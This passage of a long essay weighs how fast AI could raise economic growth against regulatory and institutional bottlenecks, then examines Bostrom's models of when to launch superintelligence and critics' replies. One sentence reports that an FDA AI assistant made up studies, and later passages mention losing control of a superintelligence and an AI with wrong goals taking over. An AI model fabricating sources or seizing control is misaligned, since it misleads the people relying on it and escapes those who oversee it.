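In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three, or just under half a percentage point a year. Economists' forecasts for the coming decade vary widely. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel,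 who expect it to add 0.7. The higher figure would roughly match the whole improvement in labour productivity growth since 2019.

The evidence from science is more encouraging, but there is less of it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which covers 2025, found that experiments had still confirmed few AI discoveries. That year a peer-reviewed workshop accepted a paper written entirely by AI Scientist-v2, a system from the company Sakana. Reviewers thought the paper good enough to present, but acceptance didn't require anyone to repeat the work. Google's AI Co-Scientist passed a harder test, because laboratory experiments supported its proposals in three areas of biomedicine. In one, it suggested existing drugs that slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in the laboratory, though this doesn't show that the drugs would work in patients.

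AI's research record in 2025 probably understates what it can now contribute, because much more capable models have appeared since then. Their results still need checking. Proof-checking software can verify a mathematical result in hours if someone has written it in a suitable form, but a claim about cells or materials has to be tested by a laboratory with no stake in the answer. If AI produces hypotheses a hundred times faster than laboratories can test them, testing will limit the pace of research.

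### What it would take to avoid stagnation

Avoiding stagnation requires much less than growth of 30 percent a year, which many critics of AI optimism argue, perhaps rightly, is implausible. Suppose technology is to keep growing at 1 percent a year with β = 2, while the number of human researchers shrinks by 1 percent a year. Total research effort then has to rise by 2 percent a year, so AI has to raise the output of each remaining researcher by about 3 percent a year, or by a factor of 19 over a century.

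AI could supply this if it gradually took over about 95 percent of research work, because people who do only the remaining 5 percent can complete up to 20 times as many projects. This is demanding, but it allows a hundred years for a change that optimists expect in ten. Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario also avoids stagnation, with growth of 2.5 percent in 2075, though this falls short of the explosion some hope for.

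Sustaining growth indefinitely is harder. A second century at the same pace would require each researcher to be about 370 times as productive as at the start, so AI would have to do 99.7 percent of the work. Eventually AI would have to eliminate nearly every weak link in research, as in models of explosive growth, but over centuries instead of decades.

The lower bar strengthens the claim that AI could prevent stagnation but weakens the claim that the world needs to hurry. AI could keep growth going by slowly taking over research, without transforming the economy within a few years, and a pause in training stronger models would leave the present ones in use. With a constant number of researchers and no AI, the first two doublings of technology would take 75 and 300 years. If scientists in every field learned to use today's systems well enough to become three times as productive, and AI never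 improved again, those doublings would take 25 and 100 years. A permanent freeze would therefore still end in stagnation, but generations later than if AI had never been built.

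## Whether AI could get past regulation and slow institutions

A new medicine needs regulatory approval before doctors can prescribe it, and a better power station needs a permit before its owner can build it. If rules, vetoes and slow organisations limit the pace of progress, AI that makes research easier may not speed up progress much, because the additional discoveries would face the same delays.

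In *Heretical Thoughts on AI*, the economist Eli Dourado recalls trying to stream a surfing clip over a dial-up modem as a teenager. It played at about one frame a second, and he decided that online video would never work. He was wrong about the technology, but he would have been right to predict that online video would never contribute much to economic growth. People spend far more on housing, health care and energy than on video, and those industries are much more heavily regulated.

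### One new drug

A company with a promising molecule first tests it in the laboratory and on animals. It then needs three rounds of human trials and the approval of a regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The trial sizes and lengths in the table are the FDA's own, as reproduced in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The success rates, for 2014 to 2023, come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*

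| Stage | Question | People | Usual length | Drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 20 to 100 | Several months | 47% |
| Phase II | Does it seem to work? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 28% |
| Phase III | Does it beat the alternative? | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 55% |
| FDA review | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | None | 6 to 12 months | 92% |

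Of every 100 drugs that enter Phase I, 47 go on to Phase II and 13 to Phase III. About seven get as far as an application for approval, and six or seven reach patients. A company therefore has to test about 15 drugs in people for each one it can sell.

A drug's clinical phase takes about 95 months on average and the work before it takes 31, according to ASPE's *Drug Development*, a study by a research office in the US health department. Together they take ten and a half years. If AI made everything before the trials instant, the drug would still take almost eight years, a quarter less. Some estimates count from the first idea for a treatment and put the total nearer 14 years. On those estimates, instant discovery would save four to six years, but most of the wait would remain.

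Trials have not been getting quicker. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that clinical development took 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025. The stages in the table add up to less than eight years even at their longest. IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) attributes part of the delay to slow patient recruitment and to gaps between trials, when a company may be raising money, negotiating with hospitals or deciding what to do next. The IQVIA Institute, the data company's research arm, found that these gaps had grown by three months. So a good part of the wait comes from slow organisations rather than from FDA requirements.

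### One power line

The developers of SunZia, a 550-mile line to carry wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, applied for federal permission in 2008. The government approved a route in 2015. New Mexico's utility regulators rejected the plan in 2018, the developers redrew the route, and construction began in September 2023. Tribes and conservation groups sued a few months later. The developers expected construction to take about three years, so even if robots could have built the line instantly, customers would have waited 15 years instead of 18.

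SunZia is an extreme case. Federal environmental impact statements, which large American projects often need, took four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, according to the White House office that oversees them. For AI, it matters that a drug trial takes time partly because bodies take time to respond to a drug, whereas no physical process required the residents and agencies along SunZia's route to take 15 years to agree.

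### How firmly the limits hold

Tyler Cowen's guess that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth relies on bottlenecks like these. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), he argues that even if AI produced good ideas for drugs ten times as fast, the rate of FDA approval would still limit progress until the FDA improved. This slightly misidentifies the bottleneck, since the FDA approves most of the applications it gets and takes less than a year over each. Gathering the evidence it demands before anyone can apply takes far longer.

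The correction does not undermine Cowen's broader point that stronger AI makes the weaknesses of everything else matter more. Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025) reproduces the passage in which he told The Economist this. His list of weaknesses includes energy, data, regulation and human stupidity. He also expects slow industries to take up a growing share of the economy. When AI makes some things cheap, people spend the savings on things that are still expensive, such as hospital care and university teaching, and the institutions that provide those are the least likely to use AI well. Cowen says that attending a faculty senate meeting would convince any AI enthusiast of his view.

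He adds that American growth has stayed close to 2 percent a year through every earlier invention. That record is a good reason to doubt a forecast of 30 percent. But growth did jump once, in the industrial revolution, and transformative AI is by definition a change at least that large.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products that use it, and the spread of those products. Electric motors did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Learning through practice is also slower in the real world. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing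 against itself, while self-driving cars needed more than two decades because their mistakes on the road can kill people.

Cowen mostly regards the obstacles as waste. Narayanan and Kapoor think some of them should stay, and that societies should not let developers rapidly scale up experiments on people in medicine or economic policy. Their case is strongest for dangerous products and weaker for office work, and one of their figures is out of date. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. Use has grown enormously since then. They also leave superintelligence out of their forecast because they consider the usual idea of it incoherent, so their historical comparisons can't settle an argument with someone who expects it.

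In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposes asking how much being smarter helps with a given task. A laboratory waiting for its cells to grow gains little from more intelligence, just as an air force with no planes left gains little from more pilots. He lists five limits: the speed of the physical world, missing data, problems too chaotic to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics, of which only the last is absolute. He thinks AI would at first run into all of them and then find ways around most, for example by inventing a cell test that replaces an animal experiment.

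Amodei concludes that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He starts from the claim that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool, drives more than half of the progress in the field. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often much later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Amodei infers that cleverer researchers would make many such discoveries quickly.

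This argument is reasonable for discovery, but treatments must also go through trials before they reach patients. At today's pace, a treatment discovered two years after powerful AI arrives would not reach patients until about year ten. Amodei's timetable works only if a typical drug gets through trials in about a year. He argues that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work, and a small benefit is hard to distinguish from chance. This is statistically sound, since a trial needs only about a quarter as many patients to detect an effect twice as large. The leukaemia drug Gleevec worked so well that it went from its first human trial in 1998 to approval in 2001.

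Three years is very fast for a drug, but it is three times as long as Amodei needs. His example is the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which he says took nine months. But the nine months ended with emergency authorisation, governments had paid for factories in advance, and so many people were catching the virus that trial results came quickly. Treatments for ageing would be much harder to test because their effects take decades to appear. Bostrom, who cites Amodei's essay, assumes that superintelligence would provide such treatments.

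### How AI could shorten the wait

AI would help most directly by producing drugs that fail less often. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, describes a comparison among small drug companies in which 75 percent of the programmes that used AI got through Phase I, a much higher share than among similar programmes that did not. If that rate replaced the 47 percent Phase I success rate in the table and nothing else changed, a new drug's chance of approval would rise from 6.7 to 10.6 percent, and companies would need about nine attempts per success instead of 15. This estimate is rough because the two sets of figures cover different companies and the AI group was small.

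Phase I mostly tests safety, though, and most drugs fail in Phase II. The AI programmes did no better than the others in Phase II, and too few had finished Phase III to compare. A likely reason for the Phase II result is that most of them used AI to design a molecule for a known target in the body. A well-made molecule still fails if the target has little to do with the disease. A smaller group used AI to find the target, and success there would matter more. Fewer failures would give patients more drugs but wouldn't make any single drug arrive sooner.

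The closest thing to an approved AI drug is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. In June 2026 it beat an approved rival in Phase III, according to BioWorld's *Takeda's zasocitinib bests Sotyktu in phase III psoriasis trial*. The FDA's decision is expected in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Takeda bought the drug in 2022, so even without counting earlier work, the process will have taken more than four years. Its status as an AI discovery is also disputed, because its inventors combined machine learning with older, physics-based simulation. Some earlier AI drug candidates have failed, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

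AI could also prepare and review applications. The FDA gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025, and some of them soon told CNN that it made up studies. Roland notes that the FDA has drafted guidance on how companies may use AI in their submissions, and that Japan's regulator has appointed a chief AI technology officer. None of this is yet evidence of quicker approvals. The possible gain is small in any case. An instant review of zasocitinib in September 2026 would have brought the decision forward by six months. AI might save more time by finding suitable patients for trials, since slow recruitment is one of the main causes of delay and speeding it up requires no change in the law.

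The overall trend is weak evidence about AI either way, because a drug that completed its trials in 2025 typically entered them around 2015, long before anyone could have used today's models to plan the trials.

Regulators might one day accept a simulation in place of some human trials, which would save far more time. Two smaller steps have already changed the work that comes before human trials. In 2008 the FDA accepted a computer model of people with type 1 diabetes as a substitute for animal tests of automated insulin pumps, and in 2022 Congress removed the general requirement to test new drugs on animals. To replace a human trial, a simulation would need a record of correctly predicting such trials' results, and that record can grow only as fast as the trials finish.

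There is good reason to insist on testing medical AI in real hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a program from the hospital software company Epic meant to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly been detecting the doctor's diagnosis.

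Finally, wealth or rivalry could force governments to change the rules. IQVIA describes regulators as trying to speed up reviews and make their countries more competitive. In 2018 China began to let drug trials start if its regulator had raised no objection within 60 working days. In July 2025 President Trump ordered faster federal permits for data centres and the power lines that serve them, largely because he wanted the United States to win the AI race. Rivalry can evidently lead a government to change its rules, but that order helps the AI industry more than it helps hospitals or housing.

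Growing wealth might not reliably loosen regulation. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, richer people choose to give up more consumption for safety, which in practice could mean stricter rules for drugs and power stations. A country that AI had made rich might be more willing to wait for new technology.

### How AI could lengthen it

Opponents of a project can use AI too. In 2025 a British couple who had spent hundreds of hours fighting a development near their home launched Objector, a service that searches a planning application for weaknesses and writes a letter of objection for £45. Plenty of objections are sound, and the service gives ordinary residents help that only wealthy ones could afford before. But someone has to read the letters, and if a planning officer spends 15 minutes on each, 100 letters take 25 hours and 5,000 take 1,250 hours, which is most of a working year.

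AI could summarise letters of objection, and developers could use it to answer them. That might restore the balance if the number of letters were the only problem. Lawsuits are different, because one good argument can stop a project even if the judge rejects all the others. Suppose a power line needs the consent of ten landowners and public bodies, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of blocking it. The line has a 35 percent chance of going ahead. If cheap legal help raises each chance of blocking it to 20 percent, that falls to 11 percent.

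AI could also flood drug regulators with applications if it multiplied the number of candidates without improving them. A few well-publicised deaths from an AI-designed drug would probably bring stricter rules for all such drugs. No one has measured how large these effects will be. The effect of extra objections depends on the procedure. They mostly add work when the authority must decide by a deadline, but they add years when it has to answer every objection first.

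### Where the gains disappear in software

Software is a useful test of the objection because hardly any of it needs government permission. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who took up an AI tool with someone similarly active a year earlier, and tracked what happened at every stage from typing code to publishing a program. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised.

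| Measure of output | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues conclude that the later stages still depend on people to review the code and decide when a product is ready. They estimate that AI's output is a poor substitute for this human effort, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero means that neither can replace the other at all. If code and human review had equal weight in a standard formula with that elasticity, unlimited code would raise output by only 26 percent.

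The gains shrink again when the software reaches the public. More new apps have appeared on Apple's and Google's stores since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen on any of the four marketplaces in the study. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and the data aren't enough to tell which. Each release counts once, however many improvements it contains, so the figures may understate what developers achieved. The study also leaves out the software that companies write for themselves, where much of the benefit could be.

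Company profits show a similar gap. In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 39 percent of respondents said AI had affected their company's operating profit, and most of those put its contribution below 5 percent. Profit is an imperfect measure because competition can push companies to pass savings on to customers. Still, drug regulation and planning approval don't explain either the small effect on profits or the missing app users. Much of the delay comes from how slowly people work together, which repealing regulations would not change.

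### What this means for the pace of AI

By the averages above, instant discovery would get each drug to patients 31 months sooner. A reform that halved the clinical phase would save 47 months, and it would also speed up drugs that human scientists discover. The difference is even larger for power lines. Someone who wants faster AI mainly because people are waiting for medicines and cheap energy therefore has at least as much reason to campaign for better trials and permits, which don't carry the risk of losing control of a superintelligence.

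But reform is hard to get. The ban on civil supersonic flight over the United States lasted 52 years before a president ordered its repeal. An accelerationist can fairly reply that companies know how to build better AI, while nobody has a reliable way to improve institutions.

How much harm a delay in AI would do depends on what kind of limit institutions impose. Suppose each drug takes eight years to test, but hospitals can run any number of trials at once. A one-year delay in AI then makes every AI-discovered drug a year late, just as it would if approval were instant. Now suppose hospitals can start trials of only 500 new drugs a year, while AI produces 5,000 candidates. The queue grows by 4,500 a year, and if AI produced no candidates for a year, hospitals would keep testing drugs from the queue. Patients would lose only whatever advantage the next year's candidates had over those already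 waiting. Medicine has some of both limits, because trials take time and also compete for a limited number of patients. A delay would therefore harm patients, but less than a count of AI's discoveries would suggest.

Slow institutions hold back AI's cures more than its dangers, because criminals who use AI to design a virus would not seek regulatory approval. But if reform cut trials from eight years to one and gave hospitals room to test every good drug candidate, patients would lose much more from each year without better AI than they do now.

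## What delay costs people alive today

Bostrom weighs the deaths that a delay would cause against the danger of launching superintelligence too soon by comparing humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient will probably die within months, though the risk on any single day is small. The operation might kill them or give them many more healthy years. They could wait for a better surgeon, but they might die first. Bostrom prefers this analogy to the common one with Russian roulette because a patient who declines the operation is still in danger, unlike someone who declines to play roulette.

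In his 2026 paper, Bostrom models the analogy mathematically from a person-affecting view. He considers how long and how well people alive today can expect to live, and leaves future generations for a later analysis. He adds that his results do not by themselves support any particular policy.

### The risk worth taking if the choice is now or never

People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have roughly a 0.07 percent chance of dying in any year, and someone who faced that risk for ever would live about 1,400 years on average. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would cure ageing and give everyone those odds. If launching it now has a probability x of killing everyone, the launch raises life expectancy when

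(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, 60 would replace 1,400 and the threshold would fall to 33 percent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, it would rise to 67 percent.

The thresholds are high because the comparison is with never building superintelligence, in which case everyone now alive dies anyway. But hardly anyone has to choose between building it now and never building it. A patient who would accept a 90 percent risk today as a last resort should still wait a month if the risk will then be 50 percent.

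### How long to wait

Bostrom next supposes that safety research steadily lowers the risk while people go on dying of other causes. Life expectancy is then highest if the launch comes after a wait of

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where ln is the natural logarithm and the other terms are:

- t*: the best wait, in years
- p₀: the chance that a launch today would kill everyone
- r: the speed at which safety research lowers that chance (a fall of 10 percent a year makes r about 0.105)
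- m₀: the yearly chance of dying before the launch, which is 1/40, or 2.5 percent
- m₁: the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch, which is 1/1,400, or 0.07 percent

If the formula gives a negative number, the best wait is zero.

If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best wait is about 8 months. If it starts at 50 percent and falls at the same rate, the best wait is 9.4 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 18.6 percent. About 21 percent of people would die during those years, but each person's chance of living to see a successful launch would be 64 percent, compared with 50 percent if the launch came immediately.

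The risk at launch is 18.6 percent in the first case too. At that level, the gain and loss from waiting another year are equal. The 2.5 percent chance of dying during the year reduces each person's expected life by 28.5 years, while the safer launch adds 27.5 years and the year itself adds one. Waiting is better only when the risk is above 18.6 percent. Applying the rule again a year later gives the same launch date, so it doesn't lead to endless postponement.

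The table shows how the best wait depends on the speed of safety research.

| Yearly fall in risk | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Risk at which to launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 69% |
| 5% | None | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1% |

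Safety research favours an early launch when it is either very slow or very fast. If research achieves almost nothing, people die while they wait and those who survive face nearly the same danger. If it is very fast, it removes most of the danger within a couple of years, so there is little reason to wait longer. The longest waits are best when research moves at a moderate pace. On this model, advocates of a pause who think safety research is making almost no progress have to show either that a pause would make it more productive or that a launch would mean almost certain death.

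### Impatience, better lives and caution

In the basic model, a year of life in the year 3000 is worth as much as next year, and a 1,400-year life is worth 35 times as much as a 40-year one. Few people value life this way. Bostrom therefore discounts future years by 3 percent a year, then supposes that life after a successful launch is twice as good, and finally assumes that people are averse to risk. The table shows the effect of adding these refinements one at a time when the risk falls by 10 percent a year.

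| Model | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years discounted | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life also twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| People also averse to risk | About 1 year | 8.4 years |

Discounting lengthens the optimal wait because most of the benefit lies centuries away, while a failed launch kills people now. A better life after launch shortens it, since every year of waiting is a year spent in worse conditions. But even if the new life were infinitely good, it would still be best to wait about three and a half years when the risk starts at 50 percent, because a safer launch gives people a better chance of reaching that life. Risk aversion also lengthens the wait. Most people, for example, would refuse a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately.

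These refinements don't change the picture much, but Bostrom's assumption that people are equally likely to die in a given year, whatever their age, matters more than it seems to. He spreads 40 remaining years of life evenly over everyone, which gives a yearly death rate of 2.5 percent. In a population of 8 billion, that would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number of about 62 million. Most deaths come late in life, so a short delay would lead to fewer deaths than the model implies.

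With the real death rate of just under 0.8 percent a year, the basic formula gives a wait of 11 years instead of 8 months in the first case, and about 20 years instead of 9.4 in the second. These figures are a little too high, because people now alive are aging and their death rate will rise. Using the real rate makes less difference in the version with discounting and better lives, where the waits become about 2 and 11 years instead of zero and 6.7. In both versions, someone who cares only about people now living should be more patient than Bostrom's main results suggest.

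### Rushing to the harbour, then waiting

The discussion so far has assumed that the risk falls at a constant rate, but Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once the dangerous system exists. Until then, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess how the final one will behave. Afterwards, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, then perhaps a year of fairly rapid progress, and then diminishing returns.

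This makes the timing of a pause important. If one year of work on the finished system lowers the risk by 65 percent, it achieves as much as ten years of earlier work that lowers the risk by 10 percent a year, and far fewer people die in the meantime. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to build the system and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it widely. In some cases it is also best to build the system sooner. In one example, the technology would normally take five years, but the best launch date is 1.3 years from the start.

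The length of the pause should also depend on what researchers find. In another version of the model, nobody knows at first how dangerous the system is. Each time safety work has reduced the risk by a fifth, researchers run a test that a dangerous system is more likely to fail. They should launch earlier if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. Bostrom notes that the tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

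The plan's main weakness is that it puts the pause when stopping is hardest. A company that has just built the most powerful technology in history will have rivals close behind, investors to pay and perhaps a government that wants to use it. The system would also have to stay under control while researchers studied it, and in Gan's model that period is itself dangerous. Anyone who doubts that a late pause would happen has much less reason to hurry towards it. However, Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire, including by never ending.

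### Whose life expectancy

People differ widely from the average in how much they stand to gain or lose by waiting. Someone in their mid-eighties may have a 10 percent chance of dying in the next year. If the risk from launching falls by 10 percent a year, launching as soon as it drops below 48 percent maximizes that person's life expectancy. A healthy 20-year-old loses almost nothing by waiting another year and would want the risk to be far lower before a launch. People who are poor, ill or unhappy also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

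Some ethical views give extra weight to the people who are worst off, and Bostrom argues that these views favour launching superintelligence earlier, since the old and sick cannot wait for it to become safer. If people have had a full life by about 70, however, the young have the most at stake, which favours a later launch. Bostrom rejects the idea that a life is full by that age, because old age is often unattractive due to illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to live longer.

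### Money and years of life

Chad Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) helps to separate how much of this depends on living longer from how much depends on getting rich. In his simplest example, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent risk of extinction for each year people use it. Society chooses how long to run AI before switching it off and keeping the gains. At the start, a year of life is worth six times what a person consumes in a year.

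In Jones's model, one more year of AI adds 10 percent to consumption and brings a 1 percent chance of losing everything. The trade is good until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, and then society should stop. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The table gives the results of Jones's equations for several values of γ, including the 1.5 that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use.

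| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times the start | 33% |
| 1.5 | 8 | 2.3 times | 8% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

With γ at 1, people accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become very rich. With γ at 2, they stop AI development after less than five years, because a second car or a larger house adds too little to a comfortable life to be worth risking their lives. Economists disagree about γ, but most plausible values are above 1, so higher incomes alone would justify only a small risk.

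People do not tire of being alive in the way they tire of possessions. As Bostrom says in summarising Jones's results, the tolerable risk rises greatly if AI also lowers mortality. Suppose that AI cut the yearly chance of dying from 1 to 0.5 percent and left incomes unchanged. People who discount the future by 1 percent a year should then accept a one-off extinction risk of up to 25 percent, whatever the value of γ. For people alive today, the case for taking large risks with AI therefore depends almost entirely on medicine, and most of it would disappear if AI brought explosive growth but no cure for ageing.

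### Barnett's case for acceleration

Barnett's January 2026 essay goes further than Bostrom's paper by drawing a conclusion about policy, which Barnett argues should mainly serve people who are alive or soon will be. He objects to arithmetic in which possible future people outweigh everyone now living, because a tiny reduction in extinction risk could then justify a policy that caused a billion deaths. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* likewise observes that the usual argument for delay treats the shortened lives of people alive today as negligible.

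Commenting online as MatthewJBar, he concedes that his case "depends in large part on the risk being low". His position is therefore more moderate than Bostrom's models, in which a launch can be worthwhile at a risk of 30 percent or more. It is also easier to refute, because evidence that the risk is high would count directly against it. But he says he would reject the argument from future people even if he thought the risk was higher.

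Barnett also regards a pause as a harm, not just a missed opportunity, which is a milder version of Andreessen's claim about murder. One critic replied that a factory that gives people cancer has harmed them, but a scientist who retires a year before finding a cure has not harmed the patients. Barnett answered that a legal pause is like holding a gun to a surgeon's head, since it stops people who are willing to help. He is right that forbidding a treatment differs from declining to invent one. However, regulators routinely forbid treatments that could injure someone other than the patient, and this isn't generally considered murder. Whether a pause is a wrongful harm depends on how much danger AI development poses to people who never agreed to it.

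### Future people and humanity's survival

The most obvious objection to these calculations is that they ignore people who have not been born. In his sharp reply, *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause". He accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one under attack. The bold claim would be that the world should hurry towards superintelligence, and the modest one that hurrying follows from certain assumptions.

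Bostrom has answered similar complaints by saying that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it could be one part of a more complicated ethics whose parts are each worth exploring. This is normal practice in philosophy, and the paper's subtitle mentions existing people. Yet he opens the paper by stating without qualification that developing superintelligence resembles risky surgery, and a reader who remembers only that line will miss that it depends on the person-affecting view. Haggstrom worries especially about such readers in governments and AI companies.

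The results are sensitive to even a little concern for the future. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait for people now living is 9.4 years, with a risk of 18.6 percent at launch. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait about 19.6 years, which would cut the risk at launch by about two thirds, to 6.3 percent.

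Many people alive today care about what happens after they die, so even someone who counts only their interests must consider the future. They want their children to have good lives, and they may want humanity to continue. On children, Bostrom replies that people also love their parents, who would gain from an earlier launch, so concern for family roughly cancels out. This reply covers only relatives who are already alive. He accepts that a wish for humanity to survive would need separate treatment.

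Defenders of the person-affecting approach cite falling birth rates, low savings and how little governments spend on the distant future as evidence that this wish is weak. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), by Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber, offers more direct evidence. The researchers asked people in Britain and the United States to compare a catastrophe that killed most of humanity with one that killed everybody. Most did not consider extinction uniquely bad, but most did when told that the future would otherwise be extremely good, which is what optimists about AI expect. People's concern for the future seems to be real but weak unless something brings it to mind, so giving it no weight is a poor description of what they want.

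### Who bears the gamble, and who agreed to it

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at the launch. One reader applied this to a launch that was certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the remaining 3 percent 1,400 years each. The average would be 42 years, two more than people can expect now, so the launch would pass the simple test, though almost everyone would call it an atrocity. The gamble that Bostrom considers has the same average and is arguably worse, because if it fails there are no survivors to rebuild.

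Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not when a risk is acceptable, and that his later models add some of what it leaves out. He also thinks that killing a random group of people differs morally from allowing a technology to develop, and that many people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. These replies explain why the two cases can deserve different verdicts, but they rely on moral considerations outside the models, and the later models still add up gains and losses across people. This is a reason to treat the thresholds as facts about averages rather than as permission to launch.

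The benefits might also be very unequal. If a tenth of the survivors got 1,400 years and everyone else kept their usual 40, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years. Launching would then raise the average as long as the risk of it killing everyone was below 77 percent, but any risk at all would shorten the expected lives of the other nine tenths. Bostrom considers how the best launch date varies with age and wealth, but he leaves aside who would receive most of the benefits.

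Haggstrom also objects that the paper never mentions consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. He suspects that most people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of being killed by AI they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000. He has no survey to prove this, but he thinks the burden of proof should be on those who want to take the risk.

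Bostrom answers that patients can decide for themselves and still benefit from an analysis of the odds. The models could inform a vote as easily as a boardroom decision. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it leaves open who should decide. The surgery analogy is least convincing on that question, because one patient's consent doesn't permit a surgeon to operate on the whole ward. Delay also affects people without their consent, since a dying person who wants to take the chance cannot opt out of a global ban. A majority vote would still override either those who want to take the chance or those who don't.

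### If AI does not cure ageing

Everything so far assumes that superintelligence would radically lengthen lives. Bostrom considers 1,400 years a conservative figure, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. The figure is conservative only if ageing is curable and the cure reaches everyone. Slow clinical trials would barely change the simple threshold, which would fall from 97.1 to 96.5 percent if the cure took eight years to reach patients after the launch. A smaller gain in lifespan would matter far more. If AI added just 20 years, with the risk falling by a tenth each year, the best wait would be about 11 years instead of 8 months when the risk starts at 20 percent, and about 20 years instead of 9.4 when it starts at 50 percent.

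The models also treat death as the worst possible outcome. Some critics fear that a badly controlled superintelligence, or a small group controlling a well-controlled one, could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Any chance of a fate worse than death would lower the acceptable risk. Bostrom mentions a possibility that would raise it: an AI with the wrong goals might take over without killing everyone.

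Medicine might slow ageing without superintelligence. If that were about to happen, most people now living could wait for a safer launch. Bostrom gives an example in which the rate of age-related decline is expected to fall by 90 percent within five years. Waiting 50 years would then harm people less than waiting ten years does now. He treats this as a variation on the main model and does not estimate how likely it is, though he covers the speed of safety research in far more detail. Progress against ageing has been slow, so he may be right to expect little from it soon. But his models imply that someone who wants both a long life and a low risk of extinction should support research on ageing, including with today's AI, because success would make waiting less harmful.

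## Temporary delay, lasting stagnation and irreversible catastrophe

Someone who dies during a pause in AI development will never benefit from a cure that arrives a year later. Humanity can wait much longer than any of its members. If it has a billion years ahead of it, it would lose very little by reaching a better way of life fifty years late, but it would lose the whole billion if a catastrophe wiped it out.

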